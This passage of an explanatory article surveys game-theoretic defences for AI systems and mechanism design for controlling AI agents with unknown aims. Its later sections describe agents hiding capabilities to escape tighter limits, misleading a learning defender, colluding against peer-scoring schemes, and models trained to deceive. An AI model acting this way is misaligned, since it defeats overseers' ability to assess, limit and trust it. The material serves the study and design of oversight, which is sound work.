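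The results are dated because both the filter, which checks 54 words, and the spammer, who adds one or two of them, are far simpler than today's. A spammer can now have a language model rewrite the whole message. The experiment is still useful as a direct comparison between a single guess about an attacker and a distribution.

### The cost of computation

If the spammer could add or remove any of the 54 words, each email would have 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, possible versions. The filter also has to simulate the spammer's choice many times for each original email it considers.

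Naveiro and colleagues limited the number of added words and considered only a sample of the possible originals. When the filter used half of the possible originals, accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 90.5%, and the typical email took half as long to process. With a tenth, accuracy fell to 84.1%. Sharing the work among 16 processor cores made the filter nearly five times as fast.

In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) simulated attacks while training the classifier, instead of modelling the attacker each time the classifier received a message. This made the approach practical for neural networks.

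### Newer tests on neural networks

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, trained neural networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images to recognise handwritten digits. Standard adversarial training uses one calculated attack per image, but their versions drew the attack from a probability distribution. The table shows accuracy on clean images and on images altered by an attack refined over many steps.

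| Training | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with random noise | 96% | 67% |
| Mixture of several kinds of attack | 97% | 70% |
| Attacks generated by another neural network | 96% | 60% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because both networks trained on an even mix of clean images and one-step attacks. Adding random noise to the attacks raised accuracy under the stronger attack from 14% to 67%. But noise is a known defence by itself, so the improvement may have little to do with modelling the attacker better. The standard method might also have done much better if it had used many-step attacks in training.

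Arce and colleagues also tried working backwards from an altered image to the likely originals, as the spam filter does. Their best version scored 81% on attacked images but only 89% on clean ones. It also needs the whole training set every time it classifies an image, which would be impractical for a large system.

These experiments test only part of adversarial risk analysis. The distributions describe how an image might change, but they are not based on what an attacker wants or believes. The tests also used small networks and simple images, so they provide little evidence about attacks on language models.

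### Where the probabilities come from

The method can't correct an expert who badly misjudges an attacker. Its supporters argue that experts will do better by answering several simple questions about the attacker's situation than by directly estimating the chance of an attack.

Gomez, Rios and colleagues tested this in April 2019 with 96 people in Spain (*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, 2024). The participants forecast three decisions over the next 30 days, including whether the British prime minister, Theresa May, would call an election. They first estimated the probability directly. They then estimated the chance of winning she would require before calling one, and her actual chance of winning. Someone who thought she would require a 60% chance but had only a 40% chance should think an election improbable.

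About 30% of the direct forecasts contradicted the same person's other answers. Gomez and colleagues used four methods to combine these other answers into new forecasts. One method assumed that the decision-maker would certainly act if the second figure was higher than the first, and it did worse than the direct forecasts. The other three allowed for uncertainty or error and did better.

Part of the improvement probably came from caution. One of the three successful formulas can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%, which limits the penalty for being wrong. About half of the combined forecasts still gave less than a 50% chance to what happened. The participants weren't security experts, and three questions are too few to show how well the method would work for attacks on an AI company. But the experiment suggests that analysts shouldn't treat an attacker as perfectly predictable, even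 when they think they know the attacker's goals.

The company can improve a poor starting estimate by learning from past attacks. A simple rule gives each possible attack a starting weight and adds 1 whenever it occurs. If both services start with a weight of 1 and the company then sees six attacks on the first and two on the second, the weights become 7 and 3, so it estimates a 7/10 chance that the next attack will be on the first. In Rios Insua and colleagues' simulation of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down, a learning program that tracked its opponent's past choices reached the equilibrium it preferred. When neither program modelled the other, both did poorly.

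However, the company often sees only traces of past attacks. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains a network defence to infer an attacker's behaviour from what the defender can observe, without a list of attacker types. For rare attacks, the starting distribution matters much more. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) finds that training against a worst-case attacker instead can produce a worse defence.

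### Attacks with no probability

A simulation can also give an attack zero probability because it was not the attacker's best choice in any draw, and the defender would then ignore it. Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding 1 to the count for every possible attack. With 1,000 draws and ten possible attacks, an attack that was never the best choice would get a probability of 1/1,010 instead of 0. The defender would still prepare for it if the damage were large enough.

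This doesn't help with an attack that nobody listed. The network that generated its own attacks in the digit experiment partly addresses this problem, because its designers didn't have to specify an attack strategy, but it could only find new ways to alter images.

The company could set aside some probability for "something else", but that alone wouldn't be enough to choose a response. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of an unknown attack that the reviewer can't prevent, the expected loss from that attack is the same whether she covers the first service 60% or 65% of the time, so the best schedule is still 62.5%. The 10% chance could still justify spending less on reviewers and more on backups or faster repairs, which can limit the damage from unforeseen attacks.

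## Rules that hold when payoffs are unknown

Adversarial risk analysis requires a company to assign probabilities to what it doesn't know about an attacker. If it can't, it can choose a defence that works against a range of attackers, or learn from past attacks. A developer or regulator can sometimes set the rewards itself, so that it needs to know less about what the other side wants.

### A range instead of a number

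Interval methods replace each exact attacker payoff with a range of plausible values. The defender then chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result within those ranges. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich developed a fast method of this kind in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* because algorithms that used probabilities were too slow for many large games.

In the example of one reviewer and two AI services, suppose the company knows only that the attacker values the unguarded first service at 7 to 9. The interval method then gives 62.5% coverage and an expected loss of 2.5. Adversarial risk analysis gave the same result when all values in this range were equally likely.

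The two methods differ if the range is 4 to 12. The interval method then covers the first service two thirds of the time, because the company loses 2.67 on average whichever service the attacker chooses. This guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's payoffs, so the company needs to know only its own losses and every target he could attack.

Preparing for the worst can be wasteful if the attacker is less dangerous than feared. The minimax regret rule instead chooses the coverage with the lowest maximum regret. Regret is how much more the company loses than it would have lost if it had known the attacker's payoffs. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) recommends this rule when worst-case protection is more than the defender needs. The table compares the rules for the range from 4 to 12.

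| What the company minimises | Coverage of first service | Highest possible loss | Highest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | 66.7% | 2.67 | 0.85 |
| Worst-case regret | 61.4% | 3.09 | 0.64 |
| Average loss, all values equally likely | 65% | 2.80 | 0.78 |

A company that couldn't survive a large loss should prefer the first rule. All three rules still depend on an accurate range or a complete list of targets. If the company chose 62.5% coverage because it trusted the range from 7 to 9, but the true value was 10, the attacker would choose the first service and the company would lose 3 instead of 2.5.

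### Attackers who make mistakes

Quantal response is a model of imperfect choice in which better actions are more likely but not certain to be chosen. If *U*ₜ is the attacker's expected payoff from target *t*, he attacks it with probability

e^(*λU*ₜ) / Σₖ e^(*λU*ₖ),

where the sum covers all targets. At *λ* = 0 he picks at random, and as *λ* grows he almost always picks the best target.

With 61% coverage of the first service, the attacker in the original example expects 1.9 from attacking it and 2.05 from attacking the second. At *λ* = 2 he chooses the worse option 43% of the time. The company's best response to such an attacker is to cover the first service about 64.5% of the time. Compared with 60% coverage, this lowers its expected loss by 0.17, from 2.8 to 2.63. If the attacker never made mistakes, the extra coverage would instead raise the expected loss by 0.18, from 2.4 to 2.58.

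Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on simulated networks in *Beyond Best Response*. A defender places a decoy on one of several machines or devices according to fixed probabilities, and an attacker who knows those probabilities picks a target. The payoffs come from published severity scores for real software flaws. On a network with eight targets, the defender's expected payoff was −48.94 when it planned for a perfect attacker and −49.88 when it planned for an imperfect one with *λ* = 2.

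Rahman and colleagues describe this difference of about 2% as an insurance premium. Each figure assumes that the plan's own model of the attacker is correct, so the difference isn't exactly what the defender would lose by changing plans. To measure the benefit of planning for mistakes, they tested both kinds of plan against the same imperfect attackers, including cases where the defender had misjudged *λ*. Planning for mistakes gave a better result in all 144 comparisons, which covered networks of 8 and 16 targets and two versions of the severity scores.

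The gains were often small. On the larger network with the newer scores, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.49, on payoffs of about −77. The plan for a perfect attacker should have yielded −76.92 but yielded about −77.4. It left five targets equally attractive, and the predicted payoff depended on the attacker picking one that suited the defender. An imperfect attacker instead split his attacks evenly among them. With the older scores, the tied targets differed much more in value to the defender, and the payoff was about 17 points lower than predicted.

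A harder test used 18 simulated attackers, many of whom didn't follow the quantal response formula. The plan for *λ* = 2 did better against 12 of them, by up to 1.08, and about equally well against two. It did worse, by 0.12 to 0.24, against the other four, who usually or always aimed at a single best target.

This offers protection with little downside, but the paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% overstate its value. Those gains come from a separate set of games with rescaled payoffs and are hard to reconcile with gains of less than 1% in the main test on the same network. The attackers' goals also all matched the severity scores, so the study tests mistakes about how an attacker chooses but not about what he wants.

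Attackers may also differ in their attitude to risk. In simulations using data from a national park, *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) found that more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, so the defender had to move its patrols.

### Learning from past attacks

A defender that faces frequent attacks can start with a poor strategy and improve it. In the repeated security game of Chen and colleagues, the gap between the defender's average result and that of the best fixed coverage shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, even if the defender sees only the combined result of each round's attacks. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

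Suppose the gap is 1/√*T* after *T* rounds. It falls to 0.1 after 100 rounds and to 0.01 after 10,000. A company that changes its reviewer's schedule once a week would need almost two years to complete 100 rounds. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier method whose gap shrinks with the cube root of *T* when feedback is limited, so it would need 1,000 rounds to reach 0.1.

Because Chen and colleagues assume known payoffs, their defender learns only which attackers appear and how many targets they hit. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows the defender's whole model to be wrong. The defender assigns probabilities to several models of the network and the attacker, then updates them as security alerts arrive. Hammar and colleagues prove that the probabilities settle on the models that fit the observations best. On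 a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers, their method blocked a larger share of attacks than SNORT, a widely used intrusion detection program.

The best-fitting explanation may still fit badly if the defender never considered the right one. Hammar and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, a malicious program that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for ransomware, and many organisations responded as if the attackers wanted money, but its purpose turned out to be destruction.

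An attacker can also deliberately mislead a defender who is learning from his attacks. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) shows that the attacker often does best by acting as if his gains were exactly the defender's losses. The defender then learns only the worst-case strategy. In the two-service example, the attacker would attack the first service whenever its coverage was below two thirds, even when the second would earn him more. Once the company had learned to cover the first service two thirds of the time, he would attack the second, and his expected gain would be 2.33 instead of 2. The company's expected loss would rise from 2.4 to 2.67.

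The company could have limited its loss to 2.67 without any learning, so here the deception cancels the benefit of learning but does no further harm. The attacker also has to give up some of his payoff while the company learns, so someone who plans a single attack has no reason to use this deception. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, prove that an attacker can always calculate nearly the best payoffs to fake in the settings they study.

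### Rewards for an agent with unknown aims

Mechanism design gives the other side a reason to reveal what it knows. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply it to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. In the Confidence Game the agent earned a flat fee, but here the designer can choose the rewards. The game has four steps:

1. The designer commits to a scheme that sets rewards and permissions for every possible report.
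2. The agent, which knows its own type, makes a report. This could be any behaviour that the designer takes into account before deployment, such as a test result or a track record.
3. The scheme recommends what the agent should do in each situation.
4. The agent observes the situation, acts, and receives the reward for its report and action.

A more capable type of agent can pass as a less capable one, but not the reverse. For example, an agent that can write a difficult program can hand in a poor one instead, but an agent that can't write it has no working program to hand in.

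The paper's revelation result lets the designer consider only schemes in which the agent reports its type honestly and then follows the recommendation. Suppose a scheme leads each type to send a certain message and then act in a certain way. The designer can replace it with one that asks for the agent's type, works out the message that type would have sent, and recommends the same action. An agent that gained by lying to the new scheme could have gained in the same way under the old one. The result doesn't make agents honest, so the designer must still rule out schemes in which an agent gains by lying about its type and then disobeying the recommendation.

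Some policies can't be achieved. Suppose a careful agent gets 5 from wide permissions and 3 from narrow ones, while a reckless agent gets 6 and 1. The designer wants to give wide permissions only to the careful agent. If each type can pass as the other, the designer has to add at least 5 to the reward for narrow permissions to keep the reckless agent from claiming to be careful. But then the careful agent gets at least 8 from narrow permissions, so it claims to be reckless.

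Bergemann and colleagues give a general test for this problem. For any loop of types, one moves each type to the treatment meant for the next and adds up the gains, leaving out any reward for the report. Here the reckless agent gains 5 and the careful one loses 2, for a total of 3. If the total is positive, no rewards can make the policy work, because they cancel out around the loop. If no loop has a positive total, suitable rewards exist. A similar test applies to what the agent learns after its report.

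Abilities that an agent can't fake break some of these loops. If the careful agent is also more capable, the designer can reserve wide permissions for agents that pass a hard test, without offering an extra reward. If the reckless agent is more capable, the designer can offer a reward that the careful agent can't claim, an extra 5 for any agent that proves the higher ability and accepts narrow permissions.

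Without such rewards, the designer in one of the paper's examples can only limit what the agent may do. If more capable agents have preferences closer to the designer's, limits based on reported ability work as well as they would if the designer knew every agent's type. If more capable agents have preferences further from the designer's, they would hide their abilities to escape tighter limits, so the designer does best to ignore the reports and set one limit for everyone.

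### Scoring one agent's report against another's

A designer that can't check a report directly may be able to compare it with a second agent's report. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, a certain condition holds half the time. When it holds, two agents both receive a high signal. When it doesn't, one of them, picked at random, receives a low signal and the other a high one. An agent with a high signal therefore thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent's signal is also high, while an agent with a low signal is sure that it is high.

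The designer treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and scores it with a version of the Brier score. The table shows the scores.

| Agent's report | Other agent reports high | Other agent reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with a high signal expects a payoff of 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. With a low signal, it expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases.

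The designer wants both agents to act when the condition holds and neither to act otherwise, but the agents always prefer to act. The scheme tells them to act only if both report high, prohibits anything else, and adjusts their rewards to cancel the preference for acting. Only the score then affects what they report. In other games, a lie might bring a further benefit, and the designer would have to multiply the scores to outweigh it. For a benefit of 10, multiplying them by 45 would be enough.

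Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can achieve any policy the agents can carry out, provided that different types hold different beliefs about the other agents. But the designer must know which beliefs go with which type. Robert Wilson criticized game theory for assuming this kind of knowledge, and Bergemann and colleagues present their result as a benchmark that might motivate less demanding schemes. They also cite experiments in which training on peer scores restored most of the accuracy that language models had lost when trained to deceive. Those experiments used an expert model's predictions instead of known beliefs.

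Collusion is a more serious problem. Honest agents in the example average 2/3, but two agents that always report high get 7/9 each, and the designer then makes the right decision only half the time. Either agent could gain by breaking this agreement, which might protect the designer if the agents can't coordinate. But there is also a bad equilibrium that needs no agreement, in which one agent always reports high and the other always low. The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, not that it is the only one, and Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to future work. Coordination might be especially easy for copies of the same model.

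### Promises and rewards that work

Honest reports also depend on the designer keeping its promises. An agent that reveals a dangerous ability in exchange for a reward gives the designer a reason to withdraw the reward and restrict the agent further. If the agent expects this, it is better off hiding the ability. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a designer might revise its scheme after seeing what the agent does. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends the analysis to agents whose private information changes over time.

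The rewards must also affect what the agent does. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested worked no better when offered outcomes they had preferred in choice tests, so a promised reward may have no effect. Rewards given during training can work even if the agent doesn't care about promises, as the experiment with a solver and an auditor showed. But training may also change the preferences that the scheme treats as fixed.

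Some schemes need less knowledge but are sensitive to mistakes. In one by Bergemann and colleagues, a weaker AI system observes a stronger system's bias and sets its rewards by reporting that bias. The designer needs to know only the largest bias the weaker system itself might have. An accurate report produces rewards that cancel the stronger system's bias, but a false report, whether deliberate or mistaken, produces rewards that sometimes lead the stronger system to take an extreme action, which the weaker system wants to avoid. If the right action lies between 0 and 1 and the weaker system understates the bias by 0.05, the stronger system takes an extreme action 5% of the time.

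### Rules that make developers exclude themselves

A regulator has a similar problem with developers, who know more about their systems than it does. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the regulator charge each developer a fee to enter the market and offer it a choice of licences. Each licence sets how much the developer may earn based on how its system performs on the regulator's data.

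Suppose the fee is 15, and a developer earns 250 from a licence if its system passes a test and nothing if it fails. If a non-compliant system has at most a 6% chance of passing, its developer can expect to earn no more than 15, so it has no reason to enter. A compliant developer with a 50% chance of passing can expect to earn 125, so it pays the fee. The regulator doesn't have to work out in advance which developers are compliant.

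Singh and colleagues used the same fee and earnings cap in an experiment with two bird classifiers. The non-compliant one often relied on the photograph's background, such as water behind a waterbird. Its licence never became valuable enough to recover the fee, while the compliant classifier's licence reached the cap.

A rule can provably keep out every non-compliant developer and admit every compliant one only if the set of non-compliant results includes its boundary and any random mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant. Many reasonable rules fail the second condition. Suppose a system must be more than 80% accurate for each of two groups of users. One system scores 98% for the first group and 66% for the second, and another does the reverse. A developer that picks between them with equal probability for each user scores 82% for both groups, so it passes without improving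 either system.

The regulator could close this loophole by treating every such mixture as non-compliant. But it would also have to reject a single system that is 85% accurate for both groups, because a mixture of two non-compliant systems could produce the same results. Checklists often have this problem, even when each item could be enforced alone. Singh and colleagues suggest regulating a weighted average of the groups' accuracy instead, although a high average can hide poor results for one group.

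The proposal assumes that developers know how their systems will perform and enter only if they expect to profit. A developer that wrongly believes its system is compliant will pay the fee anyway. A developer with a non-compliant system will also enter if it expects to gain 5 from user data whatever the test result, because that brings its total expected gain to 20. The regulator therefore still needs to estimate what developers gain outside the licence, but a rough upper limit is enough. A fee of 30 would deter non-compliant developers with outside gains of up to 15, while a compliant developer with a 50% chance of passing would still expect a profit of 95.
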